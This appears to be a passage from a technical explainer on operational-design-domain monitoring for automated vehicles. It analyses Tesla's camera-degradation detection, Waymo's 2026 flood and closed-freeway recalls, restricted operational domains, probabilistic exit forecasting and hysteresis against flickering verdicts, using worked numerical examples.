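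Better images can also mean that the monitor's threshold no longer matches what the perception software can handle. A threshold chosen for the old images may trigger alarms in glare that the new software can handle. If developers then relax the threshold too far, the monitor will miss glare that the software can't handle. NHTSA asks Tesla whether it adjusted its thresholds because of photon counting, and which cars and software versions have the feature.

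### A separate sensor

Radar would reduce the shared portion more directly, because sunlight doesn't affect it and fog and dust weaken it much less. If the radar tracked a car that the cameras missed, the monitor would have evidence of a problem. If radar cut the shared portion from 50% to 5%, unnoticed blindness in the example would fall to one hour in about 170,000.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the removal of radar in 2021 by asking which sensor a car should rely on when radar and cameras disagree. He argued that cameras are more precise, so it is better to improve them than to combine them with radar. This argument is reasonable for steering and braking, where the software has to settle on one interpretation of the road, but much weaker for monitoring. A disagreement is itself a reason to slow down or alert the driver, whichever sensor is right.

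The main drawback is false alarms. If the radar reports one ghost object every 100 hours and each one triggers an alert, the driver will get 100 false alerts for every hour in which the cameras are actually blinded. The monitor could wait until the mismatch has lasted a second or two, but the driver would then get less warning. Many car radars also filter out stationary objects, to avoid braking for bridges and signs, and such a radar might ignore the stopped lorry in the dust cloud. On an empty road, neither the radar nor the cameras would detect an object, so comparing them would not reveal that the cameras were blinded.

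Tesla has evidently considered the question internally. One of the documents it gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA describes it as particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision alone, and has asked for everything connected with it. The document isn't public, and its title is only weak evidence of what it says.

Some independent checks need no new hardware. The car knows its position, its heading and the time, so it can calculate whether the sun is low and directly ahead. It can also receive fog warnings over its data link. Both are proxy conditions, and the sun calculation would raise false alarms on cloudy evenings. But both still work when the cameras are impaired, so the monitor could use them to decide when to apply a stricter threshold to the images.

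### A separately trained network

A cheaper option is to keep the cameras and train the monitor as a separate network, with its own data and labels. This guards against mistakes caused by the perception network's training. If that network was trained on few images of dust storms and classifies dust as empty road, a monitor trained on many may recognise the dust. SoilingNet has less of this protection because it shares its first layers with the object detector.

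A second network can't recover light that never reached the sensor, so it matters how much of the shared blindness comes from the software rather than the optics. If retraining removed four fifths of the shared blindness, the shared portion in the example would drop from 50% to 10%, and unnoticed blindness would fall to one hour in about 92,000.

Even separate training may achieve less than that, because two teams at one company are likely to draw on the same fleet recordings, and a condition that is rare in those recordings will be rare for both networks. Developers can test this by collecting cases in which the perception failed and counting how many the monitor also missed. The monitor's miss rate on all foggy images could look much better, because the perception may handle most of those images well.

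### An attentive driver

Since the Williston crash, Tesla has maintained that the driver is the safeguard. In theory this is a strong answer, because the driver's eyes and brain are separate from the system. If the driver missed only one in ten of the cases that the monitor missed, unnoticed blindness in the example would fall from one hour in 20,000 to one in 200,000.

That assumes the driver is always watching. If drivers are distracted a quarter of the time and miss everything while distracted, the combined figure is only about one hour in 61,000. Long stretches of uneventful driving probably make distraction more likely. In an earlier investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA examined 956 crashes and found 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. It said such crashes happen when the driver is disengaged and the car meets something Autopilot cannot detect or respond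 to.

An attentive driver also can't see what the car's cameras see. With sunglasses and a lowered visor, the driver may have a good view of the road while glare dazzles the front camera. The driver can judge how thick the fog is, but not how much of it the software can tolerate. Tesla's argument requires the driver to compare the conditions with the system's limits, but only the car has any information about those limits. This seems to be the best reason for a Level 2 car to have a monitor even if the driver keeps full responsibility.

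The driver could learn some of the limits in advance, but Tesla's public statements are little help. NHTSA quotes a Tesla post saying that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". When somebody wrote that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these statements would have no reason to switch FSD off in fog. NHTSA asks Tesla whether they match the system's design and test results.

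The regulator has also questioned whether Tesla still wants drivers to be fully attentive. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, objected to a planned feature that appeared to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers, who are the least able to supervise it. Topka noted that Tesla's own manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention at all times.

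On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs. These cars lack conventional controls such as a steering wheel and pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). If fog or glare blinds a Cybercab's cameras, its passengers can't take over, so the car or a remote operator has to detect the problem.

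## Waymo's robotaxis on flooded roads and closed freeways in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that it operates in 15 American cities. The system is Level 4, so it can't rely on a passenger to notice a problem or take over. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because its cars failed to stay off flooded roads and closed sections of freeway. They entered closed freeway sections at least 24 times.

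### The car that detected the flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the regulator NHTSA, that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". According to Electrek (2026), this was in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept the car into Salado Creek, where it stayed for days. Another Waymo car had been in a flood incident in the same city about two weeks earlier.

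The software recognised the danger, even though the depth of floodwater is hard to judge from a car, but it did not respond properly. The recall report likewise says that on higher-speed roads, the car may slow down but not stop when it detects a lane that may be impassable.

Slowing down is the right response to a puddle because it reduces the risk of aquaplaning, but it doesn't keep a car from floating in deep water. A 2,000 kg car with a floor area of 8 m² begins to float when the water rises 25 cm above its underside, and its tyres lose half their load at half that depth. Once the car floats, a current can push it off the road.

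Waymo hasn't published the reason for the original response. One possibility is that its designers were weighing the flood against the danger of stopping on a fast road. Let $p$ be the probability that the water is too deep, $L$ the cost of driving into deep water and $S$ the cost of an unnecessary stop. The car should stop if

$$pL > (1-p)S, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{S}{S+L}.$$

If driving into a flood is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever $p$ is above about 0.5%. If the faster traffic behind makes stopping ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 5%, which is still low. Continuing would make sense only if the software applied the label "potentially untraversable" to a lot of water that was almost certainly shallow.

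Late detection was probably not the main problem, because Waymo's description of the defect concerns what the car does after it detects water. The recall report doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the flood. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 41 m to stop if the brakes take half a second to act and then slow it at 5 m/s². With that braking, the car could not have stopped in time if it detected the water from any closer.

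A test that scores only the monitor's output would count this event as a success. Suppose the software detects 95% of impassable floods, but the car stops for only 20% of those it detects, or 19% of all impassable floods. Raising detection to 99% would increase that share only to 19.8%, whereas stopping for 90% of detected floods would increase it to 85.5%. Testers therefore need to measure the whole sequence, from the water on the road to the car's movement.

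### Closing roads because of the weather

On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its cars' "approved scope of operation" to exclude more conditions in which they were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road, which in effect made their operational domain smaller. It used weather-related controls and map changes, and all 3,791 affected systems received them that day.

The new boundary uses heavy rain as a proxy for flooding. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Traffic Technology Today that it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur during intense rain. It also periodically paused service in severe weather that could cause flooding, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* (2026).

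The advantage of this remedy is that a car that never reaches a flood doesn't have to detect it or choose the right response. But it doesn't fix the defect. If a water main bursts on a dry day, weather controls won't keep the car away, and it may still slow down and drive into the water.

Waymo called the remedy interim and said it was developing a final one. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not yet described the final remedy, and it required an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy since.

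### The freeway closures of April and May

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first of the construction-zone entries that led to a recall happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Each time, a car drove past signs saying that a ramp was closed. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. It also calls the construction zones "pre-planned", so the closures were known before the cars arrived.

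An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its cars' awareness of closures and response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo said the software might have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second possible cause resembles the flood case, because the car could have had the relevant information and still done the wrong thing.

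The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June Waymo recalled 3,871 systems. It began installing new software on 16 June. The update had three main parts:

- better recognition of freeway construction zones
- a higher priority for construction zones relative to other freeway hazards
- a lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone

The last of these applies even if the first two fail, because it limits the danger after a car has entered. Waymo also introduced measures outside the car, including better identification of planned closures and more ways for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

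### The entries of October and November

The problem continued after the remedy. Waymo's next recall report lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the report, as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that were marked as closed with cones.

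These three cars were on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the date as 5 November, which would put the entries before the update. The recall report's date of 9 November seems more likely. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, from 17 November, also places the incident in the previous week. If 9 November is right, the cars entered after Waymo had tried to keep them away from such lanes.

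In another incident that week, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because cars kept entering active work zones. KQED reports that the order will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026.

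Waymo filed the second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on the remedy. The same day, Waymo filed a separate recall for cars that might not respond properly to police directing traffic by hand. It had already finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

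### How serious the record is

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events of October and November. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* also reports none from the events in April and May. This is reassuring, but 24 entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if one entry in nine led to a collision, there would be about a 6% chance of 24 entries without a collision. This calculation assumes that the entries were independent. If several cars entered the same zone on the same night, the evidence would be weaker.

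Rivers cites Waymo's figure that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is compatible with the incidents on flooded roads and closed freeways, because a crash rate does not include a car that drives past road workers without hitting anyone, and a rare hazard has little effect on an average over millions of ordinary miles. California's regulator could reasonably object to the freeway entries even if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers overall.

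The documents also don't give the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, so the failure rate is unknown. The 24 entries would be a rate of 2.4% if the cars had met 1,000 closures, but 0.024% if they had met 100,000. The missing number also makes it hard to judge the June software. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but the cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, so the rate could have fallen a good deal.

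### Is a closed lane outside the operational domain?

A closed lane can count as an exit from the operational domain or as a hazard that the car should handle inside it. Mercedes-Benz excluded "adverse" construction sites from Drive Pilot's domain, and Regulation No. 157 lists road construction among the events that require a handover to the driver. But in SAE's example of a Level 4 car that comes upon an unannounced construction site, the site is inside the car's domain. Waymo used both approaches, shrinking the scope of operation to deal with floods and, in June, mainly improving how its cars drive around construction zones.

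If a closed lane is outside the domain, the ODD monitor has to recognise the closure before the car enters. Under that definition, in each of the 24 entries either the monitor failed to detect that the car was leaving its domain, or it detected this and the car failed to act. The monitor also has to warn the car early enough for it to take a safe alternative. A car at 65 mph covers 29 m per second, so if it needs 20 seconds to change lanes and leave at an earlier ramp, the monitor must raise the alert almost 600 m before that ramp. If the camera first detects the cones at 150 m, the car has about five seconds before it reaches them.

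If a closed lane counts as a hazard inside the operational design domain (ODD), the monitor can correctly report that the car is inside its ODD while the car drives between the cones. The error is in the driving software, and improving the ODD monitor would not fix it. The monitor's job is then to check whether the driving software can still recognise closures, for example whether its cameras can detect cones from far enough away in the rain.

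The choice also affects how the car weighs one danger against another. Software that treats a closed lane as one hazard among many may give each option a penalty. If passing between two cones has a penalty of 10 and staying close behind a braking vehicle has a penalty of 30, the car will drive between the cones. If the closed lane is outside the domain, the software can treat it as forbidden and must find another option, such as braking. Waymo's phrase about "inappropriately prioritizing" other hazards suggests that its software made a trade-off of this kind, although the company hasn't published the details.

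An absolute ban on entering closed lanes can itself be dangerous, because an empty closed lane may be the only place to go if a lorry overturns directly ahead. A reasonable rule would let the car enter a closed lane to avoid a collision but treat the entry as an exit from the operational domain. The car would then have to slow down at once, look for people and leave the lane or stop safely. The rule would still prohibit continuing at freeway speed, which is the more alarming part of the defect Waymo reported.

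Whether a closure should count as outside the operational domain probably depends on the type of closure. A closed ramp or a fully closed road can be mapped before a trip, so it makes sense to exclude it. Lane closures are so common, and crews can move them so quickly, that a freeway service that excluded them all could not finish many of its trips. A Level 4 car on a freeway should be able to recognise cones and stay on the correct side of them. Somebody should still count the failures, because they endanger workers even if they are classed as driving errors.

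### Information from outside the car

A robotaxi can detect the road ahead for perhaps a few hundred metres. Its operator can draw on weather forecasts, closure notices and reports from all its other cars, and can decide where to send each car. The operator can therefore monitor the domain at fleet level, both before a trip and during it.

Dispatch limits are the simplest tool. If forecasters predict intense rain, the company can refuse trips through low-lying areas. This gives it as much warning as the forecast provides, and no car has to make an emergency stop. Cars already on the road are harder to manage because they need a new route or a safe place to wait, and a storm can affect hundreds of them at once.

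A closure notice would have been especially useful in Phoenix, where the construction was planned in advance. It can give the location and start time long before a camera could detect a sign. But road crews may start early or close a different lane. If the notice lists a 10 p.m. start and the cones go out at 9:40, a car that relies on the notice will treat the lane as open for 20 minutes after it closes.

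Cars can also warn each other. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three on 9 November. If each group had entered at a single place, and Waymo had blocked that place after the first entry, it could have prevented up to 12 of the 15 entries. The real number might be much lower, because the cars may have entered at different places or within seconds of each other. A car that enters a closure because it does not recognise it also cannot report it, so Waymo may need another signal, such as a call from the police or a check by remote staff.

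Remote staff can apply human judgement, but usually only after something has drawn their attention to the car. If a person takes ten seconds to understand the scene and respond, a car at 65 mph travels 290 m before help arrives. Remote help is therefore better suited to getting a car out of a closed lane than to preventing it from entering one. It also requires a data link and enough staff. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had to take cars off the road during a San Francisco blackout because they couldn't handle the loss of working traffic signals. Such an event can cause many cars to need help at once.

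### Distributed ODD awareness

European road authorities have considered how companies and public bodies could share this kind of information. Their association, the Conference of European Directors of Roads, funded TM4CAD (Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving), a research project that developed the idea of distributed ODD awareness. The idea is that road operators, weather services and other vehicles should supply information about conditions in a car's ODD that its own sensors cannot measure.

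The monitor still computes $\mathrm{Spec}(\hat{c})$, as in the earlier sections, but the measured conditions $\hat{c}$ come from several organisations. The road operator may know which lanes are closed, a roadside station may measure visibility, and the car measures its own speed and the state of its sensors. The car's driving system then compares these values with its own limits.

It is better for a road operator to send cars the measured conditions than to tell them whether they are inside their operational domains, because each manufacturer's domain is different. If visibility on a stretch of motorway is 120 m, one car may be inside its domain and another outside, but both can compare the measurement with their own limits. The operator doesn't know those limits, and would have to keep a list of them and update it whenever a manufacturer changed its software.

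Each value also needs a place, a time and some indication of its accuracy. If a road operator closes a lane and the notice takes five minutes to reach cars, a car up to 8.7 km away and travelling at 65 mph could reach the closure before it receives the notice. The monitor therefore has to account for how old its information may be, and treat a condition as unknown when updates stop.

Sharing data also raises the question of who is responsible for a crash. If a road operator sends the wrong lane number and a robotaxi hits a worker, the operator and the car's manufacturer may both have contributed. This is a good reason for the car to keep looking for cones even after it receives a notice that the lane is open.

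### What a proxy condition costs

Using a proxy condition, such as a heavy-rain warning, to close roads prevents some accidents but also closes safe roads. Suppose heavy-rain warnings cover a city for 120 hours a year, and the company closes 200 road sections during each warning. On average, two of those sections are flooded at any time. Each section would otherwise carry three of the company's trips an hour.

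The closures then affect 72,000 trips a year. Of these, 720 would have met a flood and 71,280 would have used a safe road. Suppose that another 80 trips a year meet floods outside the warning periods, and that on-board software detects 95% of impassable floods but wrongly detects a flood on one in 1,000 of the safe trips during warnings. The table compares the results, assuming the forecast and the software are independent.

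| Control | Trips into a flood | Safe trips diverted or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0 |
| Road closures during rain warnings | 80 | 71,280 |
| On-board detection, with a stop for one detection in five | 648 | about 14 |
| On-board detection, with a stop for every detection | 40 | about 71 |
| Road closures and a stop for every detection | 4 | 71,280 |

As long as the cars stop for only one detection in five, the closures prevent many more accidents than the on-board software does. This supports Waymo's decision to restrict its service immediately. Once the cars stop for every detection, the software prevents more accidents than the closures and disrupts about a thousandth as many safe trips. Waymo could then relax the closures, or keep both measures if reducing accidents from 40 to four justifies the diversions.

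The table doesn't distinguish minor from serious disruptions to safe trips. A diversion may add ten minutes, while an unnecessary stop on a 40 mph road can cause a rear-end collision. The table also omits the effort of developing on-board recognition. A weather rule can take effect in a day, but engineers may need months to collect examples of floods and test a new response.

A more precise proxy diverts fewer safe trips. Suppose the 20 lowest road sections account for four fifths of the flooding. Closing only those would divert about 6,600 safe trips instead of 71,280, but 224 trips would meet a flood instead of 80. Adding on-board software that stops whenever it detects a flood would reduce the 224 to about 11. Map changes can therefore complement weather controls well, because a map can identify the roads most likely to flood.

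The freeway ban is a much broader proxy. It keeps cars off every freeway at every hour to keep them out of a small number of closed lanes. A 20 km trip that takes 12 minutes at 100 km/h takes 40 minutes on city streets at an average of 30 km/h, and the car meets many more junctions and pedestrians. A restriction based on closure notices would keep most of the freeway open, but it would miss unannounced closures. Waymo tried to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes on 6 November, but cars entered closed lanes again three days later. After that, a complete ban was a reasonable temporary measure, at least until Waymo could show that its cars recognise the cones and stay out.

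## Boundaries with degrees: restricted operational domains and hysteresis

Under Waymo's weather closures and California's freeway ban, each road is either open to the cars or closed. The formula $\mathrm{Spec}(\hat{c})$ is likewise either true or false. But a car with one failed sensor can often still drive safely if it slows down. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018), from the University of Waterloo in Canada, therefore proposes letting the car recalculate its domain during the drive. The result, called a restricted operational domain (ROD), is the part of the full domain that remains permitted when part of the system is degraded.

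### From a fault to a smaller domain

Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe the proposal as a supervision layer above the driving software. It has four parts:

1. **Health monitors** check the components, for example for a dead or dirty sensor.
2. The **ROD manager** uses their reports to work out which restrictions apply now.
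3. The **ROD monitor** checks whether the car is operating within the restricted domain.
4. The **system supervisor** chooses the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

Colwell and colleagues give the example of a sensor failure that shortens the car's detection range, according to Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. A shorter range means a lower safe speed. In the slides *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki, one of the Waterloo researchers, lists this limit on speed among the basic requirements for safe driving.

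Suppose a car's domain is motorways at up to 130 km/h, by day or night. The brakes act after half a second and slow the car at 5 m/s². The formula used for Drive Pilot in fog, $0.5v + v^2/(2a) = D$, then gives a safe speed of about 130 km/h for a detection range of 150 m. Now the long-range lidar fails, and the remaining sensors detect objects up to 60 m away. The safe speed drops to 80 km/h. If $h$ is the health of the system, the manager replaces the full domain with

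$$\mathrm{ROD}(h) = \{c \in \mathrm{ODD} : v \le v_{\max}(h)\}, \qquad v_{\max}(h) = 80 \text{ km/h}.$$

A car that was doing 120 km/h is now outside its restricted domain, although nothing around it has changed. The supervisor commands it to slow down, but at 2 m/s² this takes between five and six seconds, during which the car is driving too fast for its remaining sensors.

The restriction also depends on the surroundings. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the same 60 m supports a speed of 63 km/h. If the remaining sensors include a camera that needs daylight, the manager has to remove night driving as well, and after dark the supervisor would have to stop the car. Other faults don't affect speed. With a failed left-side camera, for example, the car could keep its speed but would have to stop changing lanes to the left.

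An error in the manager's calculation is hard to catch. If the remaining sensors really detect objects only up to 45 m away, the safe speed is 68 km/h, but the ROD monitor will accept 80 km/h because it compares the car's speed with the wrong limit.

Colwell's master's thesis on the same idea, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (2018), describes a proof-of-concept implementation for Waterloo's automated research vehicle. The implementation is good evidence that engineers can build and connect the parts, but it provides little evidence about how often the manager would permit too much or too little in ordinary traffic.

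Nolte and colleagues point out that Colwell and colleagues left it to future work to feed the monitoring results into the driving software. Without that step, the software might begin to overtake a lorry at 100 km/h and the supervisor would have to interrupt it. Nolte and colleagues want the car to plan around its remaining abilities, but they note that such planning can take seconds and that critical errors need a much faster response, so they suggest the car may also need a separate fallback layer. Czarnecki's slides show a similar design, with a main channel that can degrade gradually and a second one that provides only minimal driving.

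### Replacing the verdict with a number

The Waterloo proposal changes the boundary when the car's health changes. A monitor can also replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score or a speed limit that varies with the conditions.

*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022), a later Waterloo thesis, shows why this might help. Sun tested two learned driving programs in a simulator under 27 combinations of weather and light, running each route 100 times in each combination. A condition counted as inside the domain if the program broke its safety rules less than 5% of the time. One program also estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead, and its average error on that estimate had to be below 0.2 m as well.

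The program that steered directly from the camera image did not qualify under any condition. The other program qualified for lane following in light and medium rain at noon and at sunset, but never at night. On nights with light cloud, it completed every lane-following run and broke the rules only 1% of the time, but its distance error averaged 0.24 m, so it did not qualify under Sun's rule. An increase in error from 0.19 m to 0.24 m is hardly enough to make a program unsafe.

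Sun acknowledges that a fixed boundary of this kind could raise more false alarms and suggests storing a probability of failure for each condition instead. The monitor in the thesis uses a Bayesian network, a model that combines such probabilities with evidence gathered during the drive.

Sun's rates for lane following can illustrate how this works. The second program broke its rules 1% of the time in medium rain at noon and 9% of the time in medium fog at sunset. Treat these as the initial probabilities that the software is failing. Now suppose the detected lane line disagrees with the map, and that this happens in 80% of failures but also 5% of the time when all is well. In the fog, the probability of failure becomes

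$$\frac{0.09 \times 0.8}{0.09 \times 0.8 + 0.91 \times 0.05} \approx 61\%.$$

In the rain, the same disagreement gives only 14%. A monitor that alerts at 50% would alert in the fog but need more evidence to alert in the rain. These scores depend on the initial probabilities. Sun's come from a simulator, which Sun says cannot fully represent real driving. Experts can supply the probabilities instead, as in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which uses a Bayesian network to rate a car's abilities while it drives. But its performance criteria cover only one scenario.

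A proxy condition is also less disruptive if it only changes how the car drives. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposes dividing the domain into many small ones, each with its own driving behaviour. In near-freezing weather, a car approaching a bridge would switch to a domain that allows for ice, even if no sensor has detected any. Air temperature is a poor proxy for ice, so the car will often slow down when there is no ice, but that is much less disruptive than a handover on every cold bridge.

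### A speed limit that depends on the rain

Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, calculate a speed limit from the weather. (SOTIF, safety of the intended functionality, concerns dangers that arise when no component is broken.) The limit is the speed at which the car's safe following distance to a stationary vehicle equals its lidar's detection range. They used a lidar to measure a whiteboard, a dummy and a car in different amounts of rain, and estimated the detection range from the measurements of the car. They calculated the road's friction from the depth of the water on it.

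| Rainfall | Speed limit | Estimated lidar range | Road friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 km/h | 174 m | 0.80 |
| 2.5 mm/h | 41 km/h | 90 m | 0.41 |
| 8 mm/h | 43 km/h | 105 m | 0.38 |
| 16 mm/h | 47 km/h | 120 m | 0.35 |

The drop from 60 to 41 km/h makes sense, but the limit then rises, so a car using this table would speed up by 6 km/h as light rain turned into a downpour. The rise comes from the lidar experiment, in which the car's average reflectance fell from 14 in dry weather to 2 in light rain, then recovered to 9 in heavy rain. Heavier rain is unlikely to improve lidar performance, so the way water coated the car may have distorted the result. Until someone repeats the experiment, a cautious designer would keep the limit at 41 km/h or below in all heavier rain.

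The limit also depends heavily on the formula. For a range of 90 m and a friction coefficient of 0.41, the simple stopping formula above gives about 90 km/h, more than twice Yu and colleagues' figure. Their formula gives a lower limit because it assumes the car accelerates as hard as it can during its response time, before braking.

In a simulated drive, the car's target speed was 85% of the limit. When light rain began after ten seconds, the limit fell to about 42 km/h and the car slowed down. This shows that the controller can follow a changing limit, but not that a real sensor would measure the rain correctly.

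The same framework grades bumps in the road. It uses lidar measurements to calculate how strongly a bump would shake the car, then selects whether to drive over it, slow down, steer around it, or slow down and steer around it. In a test with lidar data from a real vehicle, the monitor detected a bump and issued a command to move 3.5 m sideways and cut speed by 40%.

### Forecasting an exit

Scores and speed limits based on current conditions still give no advance warning. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, instead calculate the probability that the car will be outside its domain a few seconds from now. Let $G_{t+k}$ be the measured conditions $k$ steps ahead, $\mathcal{G}$ the set of permitted values, and $D_t$ all the data so far. The monitor computes

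$$\Pr(G_{t+k} \notin \mathcal{G} \mid D_t).$$

If this exceeds a high threshold, the car issues a critical warning, and if it exceeds only a lower one, a standard warning. Ríos Insua and colleagues give the example of ten half-second steps, so the forecast reaches five seconds ahead.

The forecast needs a model of how conditions change. The simplest one they suggest is

$$G_t = F_t + V_t, \qquad F_t = F_{t-1} + W_t,$$

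where $F_t$ is the true condition, $V_t$ the measurement noise and $W_t$ a random change from one step to the next. Suppose the domain allows rain up to a limit $L$, and the current estimate of the rain is $m$ with variance $C$. If both kinds of noise follow a normal distribution, the probability is

$$\Pr(G_{t+k} > L \mid D_t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{L-m}{\sqrt{C + k\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_V^2}}\right),$$

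where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_V$ are the standard deviations of the two noises.

Suppose the limit is 5 mm/h, with $\sigma_V = 0.5$, $\sigma_W = 0.2$ and $C = 0.08$. If the rain is now about 3 mm/h, the probability of a reading above the limit in five seconds is 1%. It rises to 12% at 4 mm/h and 28% at 4.5 mm/h. With warning thresholds of 10% and 25%, the driver would get no warning at 3 mm/h, a standard warning at 4 mm/h and a critical warning at 4.5 mm/h.

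A five-second forecast covers only half the time Regulation No. 157 normally gives a Level 3 driver to take over. Ríos Insua and colleagues say the forecast should at least cover the driver's reaction time plus a safety buffer. Looking ten seconds ahead raises the figure at 4 mm/h from 12% to 17%, because the rain has more time to change. The monitor would therefore warn more often in the same weather.

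The simple model also has no trend, so its forecast stays centred on the current estimate even if the rain has been getting steadily heavier for a minute. It predicts the next readings rather than the rain itself. The probability that the true rain will exceed the limit is about 7% at 4 mm/h. A gauge that always reads too low would make both figures too low.

To catch sudden changes, Ríos Insua and colleagues add a warning for any reading that was very unlikely under the forecast. They also forecast whether the driver is alert. If the driver doesn't respond and conditions become too dangerous, the car should enter an emergency mode. They tested the algorithms in a simulated case study. Engineers can also train a network to predict exits directly.

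### Flicker at a sharp boundary

Brettin and colleagues give 90% humidity and a 250-millisecond delay in a remote-control link as examples of limits where the verdict may switch back and forth. They warn that when conditions hover around such a limit, "there could be many unperceived switches" between inside and outside. If a fault occurs while the car is outside, whether it can stop safely may be a matter of luck. They leave the analysis of this switching to future work.

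Sensor noise can make the verdict switch back and forth even in steady conditions. Suppose the limit is 5 mm/h of rain, the true rate is exactly 5 mm/h, and a sensor takes one reading a second with independent errors of standard deviation 0.5 mm/h. Each reading is equally likely to be above or below the limit, so the verdict changes 30 times a minute on average.

Hysteresis reduces this. Let the system switch off when a reading exceeds 5 but switch on again only when one is below 4. A reading below 4 is two standard deviations from the true value and has a probability of 2.3%. In each second, the system switches off with probability $p = 0.5$ if it is on, and switches on with probability $q = 0.023$ if it is off. The average number of switches per second is

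$$\frac{2pq}{p+q} \approx 0.044,$$

or about 2.6 a minute.

This gap is still too narrow for such a noisy sensor. If the true rate is 4.5 mm/h, halfway between the thresholds, each reading has a 16% chance of being above 5 and a 16% chance of being below 4, and the system switches 9.5 times a minute.

A dwell time, which requires a condition to hold for some time before the verdict changes, is a stronger remedy. If the system needs ten readings in a row below 4 mm/h to return, switching almost ends. But at a true rate of 4.5 mm/h, which is permitted, it would wait more than three years on average for ten such readings. Even at 4 mm/h the average wait is 34 minutes. The rain has to ease to about 3.5 mm/h before the system returns within half a minute.

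Averaging works better in this example. The average of 25 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the two thresholds can be much closer together.

| Rule | Switches per minute at 5 mm/h | Switches per minute at 4.5 mm/h | Share of time on at 4.5 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off above 5, on below 5 | 30 | 16 | 84% |
| Off above 5, on below 4 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 50% |
| Off above 5, on after ten readings in a row below 4 | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
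| 25-second averages: off above 5, on below 4.7 | Less than 0.01 | Almost none | Almost all |

Averaging delays the alarm. If the rain jumps from 3 to 9 mm/h near the end of one 25-second block, the average may not pass 5 mm/h until the end of the next block, up to 33 seconds later. At 100 km/h, the car would travel more than 900 m in that time. The designer can add a rule that a single reading above 7 mm/h switches the system off at once. At a true rate of 5 mm/h, noise would trigger that rule about once every nine hours.

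All of these figures assume that each error is independent of the last. A smear on the windscreen could make every reading 1 mm/h too high for ten minutes, and neither averaging nor a dwell time would correct that.

A graded response makes flicker less harmful. Between dry weather and light rain, Yu and colleagues' speed limit falls by about 7.6 km/h for each additional millimetre of rain per hour. An error of 0.5 mm/h therefore changes the limit by about 4 km/h, which a controller can easily smooth out.

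### Whether the extra modes are worth it

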